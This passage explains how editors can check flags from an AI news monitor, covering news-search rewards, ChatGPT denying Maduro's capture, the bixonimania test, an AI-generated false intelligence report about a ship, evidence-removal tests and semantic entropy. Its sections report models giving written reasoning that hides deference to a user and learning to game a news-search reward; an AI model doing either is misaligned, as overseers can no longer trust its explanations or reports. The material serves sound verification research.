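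These rules fit their own tasks. In the picture benchmark, the picture contains the evidence that the model was supposed to use. The rules go wrong when someone applies them to a monitor and checks its claims against today's news instead of the evidence it used. By that test, RuntimeWire's article about the Black Hat talk would have counted as a hallucination until another outlet had the story, and would then have stopped counting as one although its text had not changed. The captions its agents had read supported the article from the start.

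Some fact-checking methods include a category for claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) has a model read search results and then choose "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses the label "not enough info". If one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and another finds nothing, it keeps the verdict of the annotator who found evidence. A monitor can adopt both ideas by leaving unmatched flags unresolved and changing their status when evidence arrives.

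### How such labels would train a model

Labels like these can also change a model's behavior if developers use them as rewards. Suppose a training program gives a model +1 for each statement that a news search supports, −1 for each one it does not support, and 0 for saying nothing. The model earns +1 for repeating a story from this morning's front page. If it instead flags an event that no outlet has reported, with strong evidence and a 90% chance of being right, an immediate search finds nothing and the model gets −1, the same as it would get for inventing the event.

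Better evidence does not reduce the penalty, which is the same whether the model read ten independent witness accounts or none. A model that adapts to this reward will learn to repeat published news and flag nothing else. Delaying the reward helps somewhat. With the delays in the table, the flag's average reward is about −0.3 if the search happens after three days and +0.4 after two weeks, which is still well below the reward for old news.

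This conclusion follows from the scoring rule, not from an experiment, and real training combines many rewards. But parts of this setup are in use. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more factual long answers, evaluates them with a version of SAFE's "supported" and "not supported" labels. To save money, its researchers replaced Google Search with Wikipedia, which is reasonable for general knowledge but would work poorly for breaking news. *FActScore* likewise does not penalize declining to answer, and Min and colleagues note that Perplexity should have scored perfectly if it had copied the right Wikipedia page.

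### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

A model can also reject a true event because its training data does not mention it. Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that day. A little before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked the free, default versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

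Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". But Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that major news organisations had already published the story, and that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly. A proper news search would have confirmed the premise, so the test does not show a corroboration check failing on an unreported event.

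The tested version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data would not have mentioned the raid whether or not it happened. The lack of any mention therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the odds, but ChatGPT answered as if it were strong evidence against the raid.

The cutoff alone does not explain the mistake. When researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the researchers blame the software that decides when a question needs a search. Marcus had found the problem apparently fixed within a couple of hours of first reading about it.

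Perplexity's explanation is more worrying for monitoring. A spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and according to Columbia Journalism Review, the system may therefore have spent less computing effort on it. Some suspicion is reasonable because surprising claims are often false, but a monitor exists to find the ones that are true, and checking them less makes them easier to miss. These were consumer chatbots of early 2026, and newer ones may search more readily, but a monitor that uses a language model to screen its own flags could make the same mistake if the model has no access to live evidence.

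### What corroboration prevents

The same day also gives a good reason to check against the news. After the capture, AI-generated pictures of it spread widely. One showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, whereas the agents in authentic images were not in fatigues. PolitiFact reports that an X user said he had made the picture with AI. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found watermarks from Google's AI tools in some of the viral pictures, at a time when the US government had confirmed the capture but had not released official photographs of Maduro in custody.

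A monitor reading those posts could have correctly flagged the capture but included several false details from the pictures. Checking each claim separately against reliable outlets would have confirmed the capture and left the airfield scenes unconfirmed. An editor who held back the scenes would have lost little, since the capture was already public.

Corroboration also works well once coverage exists, as Duong and Do's results suggest. In the example with 1,100 flags, publishing everything at once would put out ten false reports for each true one, while publishing only the flags with a match after two weeks would put out 77 true reports and no false ones. Waiting is clearly better for a historical database, or for an event where a two-week delay makes no difference. For a warning, it makes sense to let a match confirm a flag but to treat a missing match as only lowering the flag's probability,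 by an amount that depends on how much coverage the event would normally get and how quickly.

### When sources copy one another

All of those figures assume that false flags never find a match, which may be too generous. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. They published two blog posts and two research papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The papers contained many signs that they were fake. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

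By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to general questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, scientists also cited the preprints as genuine in a paper that the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and later retracted.

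Before the retraction, someone checking whether the disease existed could have found two blog posts, two preprints, three chatbots and a journal article that all seemed to agree it did. All eight traced back to one team that had made the disease up, so the other seven added no evidence to the first blog post. If the eight had been independent reports, each ten times as likely for a real disease as for an invented one, together they would have multiplied the odds that the disease was real by 100 million.

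Copying is especially damaging when most flags are false. Suppose that, within two weeks, websites repeat the rumours behind 2% of the 1,000 false flags in the example. The check would pass 20 false flags alongside the 77 true ones, and its precision would fall from 100% to 79%. If the rumours behind 5% were repeated, precision would fall to 61%. This could easily happen with local rumours, since the posts that mislead a monitor can also mislead a small news site.

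A monitor can create its own corroboration. If it publishes a mistaken flag and an automated news site rewrites it, the next search will find an article about the event. The article may add a headline, a photograph and a few plausible details, which make the copying harder to spot. An editor therefore needs to trace each report to its source and leave out any that lead back to the flag or to the same posts the model read.

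## Can the flag be traced to evidence the model had?

An editor can check whether a flag has any support by reading the posts, documents or sensor readings behind it. During the 2026 war with Iran, US officials did this only when their forces were about to board a ship.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, was the first news report of an incident that spring. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before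 the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with help from AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the format of a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

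The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, but it could also have been a bad inference from an ambiguous entry, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. Either way, a news search could not have settled a question about a secret cargo. It would have been more useful to ask which line of the manifest, or which intercepted message, identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. If the chatbot had invented the cargo, there would have been no such line or message to find. If it had misread a line, a weapons specialist could have read the same line and objected.

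Officials stopped the operation by examining the underlying intelligence, so the evidence needed to catch the error was available before the planes took off. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

### Tracing a flag claim by claim

Suppose a monitor issues this flag at 7:05 am: "An explosion at the Northgate chemical plant at about 6:40 this morning injured several workers." The model had read three items. A resident posted at 6:44, "Huge bang from the plant, my windows shook." The power company's log shows an outage in two neighbouring streets at 6:41. At 6:52, someone else posted that two ambulances had just gone in through the plant's gate.

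The editor first splits the flag into separate claims about what happened, where, when and to whom, because a sentence with three well-supported details can easily include a fourth that has no support. The editor then asks the model for the exact passage it relied on for each claim, with a link and a time.

Next, the editor opens the original source. A model's quotation isn't enough, because models can invent sources as well as events. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026. In one case, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious. The monitor should keep a copy of everything it reads, since people delete posts. A program can then search the copy for the quoted words, but a person may still be needed to notice that the post is a joke or that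 its photograph shows another town.

With the original open, the editor checks whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. It is not enough for the passage to share a topic or a few names with the claim. Hobbs and Hinson give an example from their own company, where an AI-drafted message credited an attorney with an appellate decision that he had written about but never litigated. The attorney and the decision were both real, so someone skimming the source would have found both and might have accepted the claim.

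Applied to the Northgate flag, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Closest passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There was an explosion | "Huge bang from the plant" | Inferred, since a bang can have other causes |
| It was at the Northgate plant | "from the plant" | Supported, if the resident judged the direction correctly |
| It happened at about 6:40 | Outage at 6:41, post at 6:44 | Supported to within a few minutes |
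| It injured several workers | Ambulances entering the gate | Unsupported, since ambulances may attend as a precaution |

The editor can now cut the flag down to what the evidence supports, which is that a resident heard a loud bang from the plant at about 6:40 and two ambulances have gone in. An explosion is a possible explanation, and the editor should remove the claim about injuries. The shorter flag is still well worth a phone call to the plant.

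If the flag also gives a cause, that claim needs to be traced too. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) compared the causal links that models found in disaster posts with a graph built from experts' reports. When the posts didn't contain enough evidence, even advanced models relied on prior associations and produced plausible but unverified links. For example, a model might say that an explosion cut the power because both events happened at about the same time, even though no passage connects them.

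#### Inferences that no single passage supports

A strict version of this procedure would delete the word "explosion", because none of the three items entails an explosion. That would be a mistake if the three together make one much more likely. A checker that compares each claim with one passage at a time will reject every flag inferred from several clues.

The clues have to be weighed together. Suppose the plant has an explosion on one morning in 1,000, and each of the three clues is five times as likely on those mornings as on others. If the clues are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, which raises the probability of an explosion from 0.1% to about 11%.

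But the clues may not be independent. An electrical transformer can fail with a loud bang and cut power to nearby streets. If that happened, the bang and the outage are closer to one clue than two. Counting them as one reduces the combined ratio to 25 and the probability to 2.4%. The editor should therefore mark the explosion as inferred, list the supporting clues, and write down the best alternative explanation. Whoever calls the plant can then ask about a transformer failure as well as an explosion.

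### The removal test

A passage may fully support the model's answer without having influenced it. A model can settle on an explosion because explosions at chemical plants are a familiar story, then find a post to cite. The removal test checks for this by rerunning the model with the same instructions and material, minus the supporting passage.

Outputs vary between runs, so one repeat isn't enough. If the model flags an explosion in 19 of 20 runs with the resident's post and in 1 of 20 without it, the flag clearly depends on the post. If the model still flags an explosion in 17 of 20 runs without the post, the flag comes mostly from something else, such as another item, the wording of the instructions or a pattern from training.

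*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for fact-checking models. The model reads a set of sentences, labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for a fixed number of rounds. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" as soon as the supporting sentences are gone.

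Off-the-shelf models often didn't change their answer when the evidence for it was removed. When the sentence establishing that Queen is a British rock band formed in London was removed, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, still supported the claim and cited a different sentence. Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on knowledge from training than on the evidence provided.

One of their measures, immediate sensitivity, shows how much the first deletion matters:

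immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ ÷ *a*₀

Here *a*₀ is the share of claims that the model labels correctly with all the evidence, and *a*₁ is the share that keep that label after the first deletion. If these shares are 90% and 63%, the model's immediate sensitivity is 0.3. If no claim kept its correct label, the sensitivity would be 1. Deng and colleagues also trained models on each claim with and without its evidence, teaching them to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. On four datasets, these models depended more on the evidence than models with standard training.

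The test may be easier to interpret for a monitor than for general knowledge, because a model can't remember this morning's explosion from its training the way it may remember Queen. If the model still flags an explosion after everything that points to one is removed, the flag probably came from the instructions or from a familiar pattern.

Removing evidence to test a flag only works if all the supporting evidence is removed. If a dozen posts describe the same bang, deleting one leaves eleven that still support the flag. Copies of a single post also have to be removed together. Deng and colleagues faced a similar problem, because fact-checking datasets usually list enough evidence to settle a claim but may leave out other sentences that also support it. They had three models look for additional supporting sentences and kept those that a majority found.

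#### Changing the evidence instead of deleting it

Altering a passage can reveal more than deleting it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to alter the text. One replaces the passage containing the key fact with an irrelevant one. The other has a language model rewrite the text so that it stays coherent and mostly unchanged but no longer supports the answer. Two postgraduate students then checked the rewritten evaluation examples and kept only those that lacked sufficient evidence. Without that check, a model might rightly keep its answer because the rewrite still supported it.

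For the Northgate flag, an editor could change "plant" to "quarry" throughout the posts. A model that is using the posts should now report an event at the quarry. If it still names the chemical plant, the location came from somewhere else. The analyst in the ship case could have replaced the cargo entry with "ceramic tiles" and asked the same question again. If the chatbot still reported nuclear components, the entry could not have been its reason. (Anyone doing this needs to keep the altered text well away from the live feed.)

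The removal test does not show whether the evidence supports the flag. The model that flagged a bridge collapse after reading three complaints about heavy rain would probably pass, because it would no longer flag the collapse if the complaints were removed. Tracing would catch that error. The removal test is useful for finding citations that the model added to an answer it would have given anyway.

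#### Why the model's explanation is not enough

Asking the model why it raised the flag would take much less work, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Its written reasoning treated location as a key feature, but a changed version of the input suggested that the model was not relying strongly on location.

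In another example, a user's stated opinion changed a model's answer to a question about someone's behavior from "yes" to "no". The model didn't mention in its reasoning that it was deferring to the user until it had further training. An editor who asks "Has there been an attack on the port?" could unintentionally sway a model in the same way. Running the model again with a neutral question, such as "What do these posts report?", can show whether it still reports an attack.

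*RFEval* (2026) tests stated reasoning by inserting a flaw into it. A response that openly corrects the flaw can count as faithful, but one that corrects it silently counts as unfaithful because the written reasoning no longer explains the answer. An editor can still use an explanation as a list of passages to open and remove, but shouldn't count it as extra evidence for the flag.

### How accurate are automatic grounding checkers?

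A monitor that raises hundreds of flags a day will need software to do some of the tracing. A grounding checker tests whether a given document supports a claim. It doesn't need news coverage, so it can run as soon as a flag appears.

Models need this kind of check even when they are given the source text. Hobbs and Hinson report that on Vectara's summary leaderboard in October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

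The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing would score 50%.

In November 2026 the two best checkers, nimble-v4-max and GauntletScore, each scored about 79.5%. GauntletScore led by 0.06 points, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Nimble-v4-max is a single model that answers typed questions with probabilities. GauntletScore, made by Hobbs and Hinson's company, combines three models from different providers. Two fast models check every claim, and a slower one also checks it unless both fast models find it supported with high confidence. The system starts from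 even odds and updates them with a capped likelihood ratio for each answer. It counts evidence with a shared origin only once and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

Scores vary widely between tasks. GauntletScore scored 90.6% on one dataset but 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. None of the other leading systems did much better on ExpertQA. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore scored 76.5%, while the six single models with the highest averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%. A monitor that reads long documents is therefore likely to make more errors than the average score suggests.

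Used alone, each of the two fast models accepted about 89% of supported claims but also about 33% of unsupported ones, so a "supported" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (89/33). If half of a monitor's claims have support, that verdict raises the probability of support from 50% to 73%, and an "unsupported" verdict lowers it to about 14%.

Errors also add up when a flag contains several claims. If a flag has four supported claims and the checker accepts each supported claim 89% of the time, it will accept all four only 63% of the time, assuming independent errors. An editor who discarded every flag with a failed claim would lose more than a third of such flags. Since missing an early signal may have serious consequences, it makes more sense to open the source when a claim fails than to discard the flag.

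Some verdicts are much more reliable than others. The two fast models agreed with high confidence that 5,911 claims were supported, and they were right about 98.7% of them. These claims made up only a fifth of the test set, and accuracy would be lower for a monitor that produced a larger share of unsupported claims. Still, the result suggests that software could handle the easy claims while people read the sources for the rest.

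Because GauntletScore requires two models to agree on a contradiction, it also misses some unsupported claims that one model would catch. In a sample of 2,992 claims, it rejected 2.0 percentage points fewer of the unsupported claims than its slower model did alone, but accepted 2.7 points more of the supported ones. The overall scores were statistically indistinguishable. The more permissive system may be preferable for a $10 phone call, but boarding a ship requires the stricter one and a person who reads the manifest.

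### Tests on trade press and health posts

Checkers assess claims a model has already written. Two studies from 2025 tested how well models extract claims from the kinds of material a monitor might read.

The news-lead study by Hagar and colleagues used trade-press articles about AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers read 20 articles and listed 75 examples of newsrooms using AI. OpenAI's o3, the best of five models, found 72 of them and returned seven items that weren't on the list, which gives the F1 score of 0.94. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, returned only two extra items but missed ten of the 75. GPT-5 returned 24 extra items and missed 15. An extra item may be something real that the researchers had not counted rather than a fabrication.

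Judging newsworthiness was harder. On a five-point scale, the models matched the researchers' average rating exactly on 14% to 46% of items, though they were usually within one point. The researchers often disagreed with one another, so the models had no firm standard to match.

Hagar and colleagues then ran o3 for a week on articles found by Google Alerts. It extracted 274 items from 89 articles, at a cost of about 15 cents per daily run, and a reporter on the beat reviewed a random sample of 20. The reporter agreed with half of o3's "highly newsworthy" ratings, and o3 had given that rating to half of the items the reporter considered highly newsworthy. Three of the items that both rated highly were new to the reporter. Four items were duplicates, because the system processed each article separately and could not tell when two covered the same thing.

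The items o3 overrated were always described too vaguely, with phrases such as "AI-driven investigative tools", while the reporter wanted named sources, dates and details of what a newsroom had done. Tracing can help here, because an editor can't trace a flag that makes no specific claim about what, where, when or who. But a grounding checker can't settle whether a lead matters, because no passage in a trade article establishes that. The models were all from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

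In the second study, *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to estimate from single posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye) how likely an outbreak was, how large and severe it was, and what had caused it. GPT-4's outbreak probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 with the correct values. Compared with eye specialists, it identified causes with a specificity of 83–100% but a sensitivity of only 32–71%, meaning that it seldom named a cause the specialists did not see in the post but often missed one they did. For a monitor, missing a cause is probably better than inventing one, because it leaves the flag incomplete rather than misleading.

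The researchers used a program to generate 1,152 of the posts from templates, so they knew the correct answers in advance. None of the outbreaks they described had happened. A model got a good mark if it read a convincing post about a school outbreak and rated an outbreak as likely. That is the right way to test reading, but a model can do very well on this test without being able to recognise a false post.

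### When the source itself is wrong

Neither tracing nor the removal test solves that problem. If a resident invents the bang at Northgate, the editor will find the post, the post will support the claim, and removing the post will make the flag disappear. Something similar may explain the headline about an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv that X's chatbot Grok produced in April 2024, before any such strike had happened. The editor also needs evidence from outside the posts.

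Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, compared disaster posts with physical data. The posts came from a collection of more than 200,000 about six earthquakes. The physical data came from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that estimates shaking, deaths and economic losses soon after an earthquake. A small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, read each relevant post alongside the PAGER summary and the estimated shaking at the post's location. It then rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and gave its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged three runs for each post.

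They sorted the posts into four groups by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each. A responder could use the plausible, high-confidence group for a first briefing, and send someone to check a plausible but low-confidence post about a damaged bridge. Separate reports seem more useful than one summary of all the posts.

The evidence for the scores themselves is thin. Douglas and colleagues measured how widely the ratings varied using entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same rating and 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common. The plausibility ratings scored between 0.89 and 1.82 bits, so the system did not rate every post the same, but completely random ratings would have scored close to 2.32. The researchers did not test whether plausible posts were more often true, and they say their system is not a fact-checker.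 Many of the confidence ratings were 100, the maximum, which fits earlier findings that models are overconfident when asked to rate themselves.

Checking plausibility can also count against a true report. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in Bangkok but caused little structural damage elsewhere in the city. Douglas and colleagues point out that a system using regional estimates might have rated a post about the collapse as implausible. A monitor that discarded posts with low ratings could have lost the first reports of the collapse, even if they came from eyewitnesses.

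## What does the model's own uncertainty reveal?

An editor can also test how certain the model is of its own flag. This takes seconds and needs no outside source, so it works before any news report exists. The simplest test is to repeat the question and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these dates would have looked plausible, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

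### Four ways to measure uncertainty

Repeated answers are harder to compare when they are whole sentences, because two answers can use different words for the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

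semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*, and the sum covers all groups. The main version calculates *P*(*c*) from the probabilities the model gives to its words. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group and performs about as well.

Suppose an editor asks a model five times what happened at the Northgate plant:

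| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | "There was an explosion at the plant", "The plant exploded", "An explosion hit the plant" | 3/5 |
| Transformer failure | "A transformer blew" | 1/5 |
| Fire | "The plant caught fire" | 1/5 |

The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 1.37 bits. The possible range is 0 to 2.32 bits, as with the plausibility ratings of earthquake posts. The grouping needs care. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated a full date and the year alone as different meanings, which made a correct answer look uncertain. "At 6:40" and "early this morning" could cause the same problem in a flag.

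For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer them again. An editor who did this with a flag about an explosion might find that the explosion appears in every answer while the number of injured changes.

In the second test, P(True), introduced in 2022, the model reads several of its own sampled answers, then its main answer and a question about whether that main answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true" as its next word. In the third, the model states its confidence as a number. The fourth uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Training a probe requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

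Researchers usually compare these tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simple probe. The probe did worse when its training questions differed from the test questions, which is a serious drawback for detecting new kinds of event.

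Later comparisons have been less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested three of these scores on 50 very hard science questions with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement between repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the differences were well within the margin of error.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

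Repeated sampling works best at catching details the model has made up arbitrarily. A model that has never seen someone's birthday could give any of hundreds of dates, so its answer is likely to change between samples. A misreading usually repeats, because the same words lead the model to the same wrong interpretation. The Stanford hospital model that took "discharge" as a sign of infection could easily have made the same mistake ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address consistent errors of this kind.

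Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from four small open models to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they classed the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well each method separated correct answers from the two types of error:

| Test | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors that repeat |
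|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than chance at telling repeated errors from correct answers, because correct answers sometimes vary a little and the researchers had selected errors that did not vary at all. Low entropy is therefore a poor reason to trust a flag, though high entropy is still a good reason to check it again. The problem may also grow as models improve, since larger models in the study made far fewer errors that varied but about the same number of repeated errors, or slightly more.

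Ding found a similar problem with gpt-4.1, the larger model in the same family. Participants in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers from the model to each science question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The exact figure is specific to a 2025 model and very hard questions, but an editor who accepted every flag with 80% agreement would have no warning of errors like these.

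#### Missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge

Kim and colleagues propose separating errors by their likely cause by asking the model the same question in about ten wordings. If any wording produces the correct answer, the model has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a similar mistake people make. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. A confident error that appears in every wording is a confabulation, and probably means that the model lacks the knowledge.

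Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, to mean arbitrary wrong answers. In their example, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion, because the right answer sometimes appears.

The type of error affects which remedy to choose. In tests on two small models, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Signals from the model's activations were the most useful for detecting confabulations, whose wording contains no hint of doubt.

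Applying these labels requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody does for a new flag. Rewording the question is still useful. If a model reports an explosion under one wording and a transformer failure under another, the editor should reread the posts to see which they support. But if no post mentions injuries, rewording the question won't produce a reliable injury count.

### Why models guess

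Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns patterns from a large amount of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The researchers prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, and that a model's error rate on the first task is at least roughly twice its error rate on the second. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

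The second cause is grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Ordinary grading therefore pushes a monitor towards flagging too much, whereas the reward based on news searches discussed earlier would push it towards repeating old news.

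When Kim and colleagues added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the prompt, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, and admissions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A monitor's prompt should likewise offer "nothing to report" as a normal answer. In the study, however, the instruction barely changed the share of semantic illusions, and uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained.

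#### Events and things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested how models respond to more than 60,000 invented names. The names recombine parts of real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash", and none appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated the invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant. Newer commercial models showed the same pattern, with Gemini 3.6 Flash at 9% and 31% for invented events and other named things.

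The wording of a question can therefore create a false flag. When asked where the Delta Air train crash took place, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Neutral questions like the one suggested earlier don't assume that the crash happened. Admissions of ignorance also need checking. Qwen 3 8B replied that no such crash was well documented, but then added an invented story about a plane grounded by a train derailment in Atlanta. In a sample of 64 responses that declined to answer, 17% contained false information of this kind.

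Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often avoid these mistakes, probably because they decline to answer when the search finds nothing. Declining is right when the user asks about an invented festival, but it would also suppress a true flag about an event that happened ten minutes ago.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested more broadly whether models admit ignorance. They asked 14 models without web search 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the training cutoff, obscure facts, and values removed from a supplied document. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged on 28% of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 86%. A check by human readers suggested that the automatic scoring put the rate of such answers about 14 percentage points too low on average.

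The questions about documents are closest to a monitor's work, and the results were encouraging. On the items used for a direct comparison, models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and gave the right value 99.2% of the time when the researchers restored it. But the word "redacted" marked each gap, and a stream of posts has no such marker where a casualty figure is missing. Models that did well on one kind of question also didn't always do well on another. For example, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on questions about missing values but tenth on questions about invented things.

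Şenol and colleagues also told the models to state a confidence of zero whenever they did not answer the question. Depending on the model, 7% to 80% of refusals came with a zero, and many came with the maximum instead. The models that gave the maximum may have been rating their confidence in the decision to decline. An editor should therefore ask for confidence in one specific claim, such as "there was an explosion", and not in the whole response.

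### True events that look improbable

An editor can easily count the rarity of a real but surprising event twice. An explosion at a given plant on a given morning is very unlikely, so a well-calibrated model should already give it a low probability until the evidence is strong. In the earlier Northgate calculation, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 gave a probability of 2.4%. If the model reports 2.4% and the editor discounts it again because explosions are rare, the estimate falls to about 1 in 40,000. That is probably too low to justify a phone call to the plant, which a 2.4% chance would justify.

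The tests differ in how strongly they penalise novelty. P(True) and stated confidence should both reflect how likely the event seemed beforehand, while semantic entropy depends more on how clear the evidence is. If a post plainly states that a bridge has fallen, the model may report a collapse in all 20 runs, even though collapses are rare.

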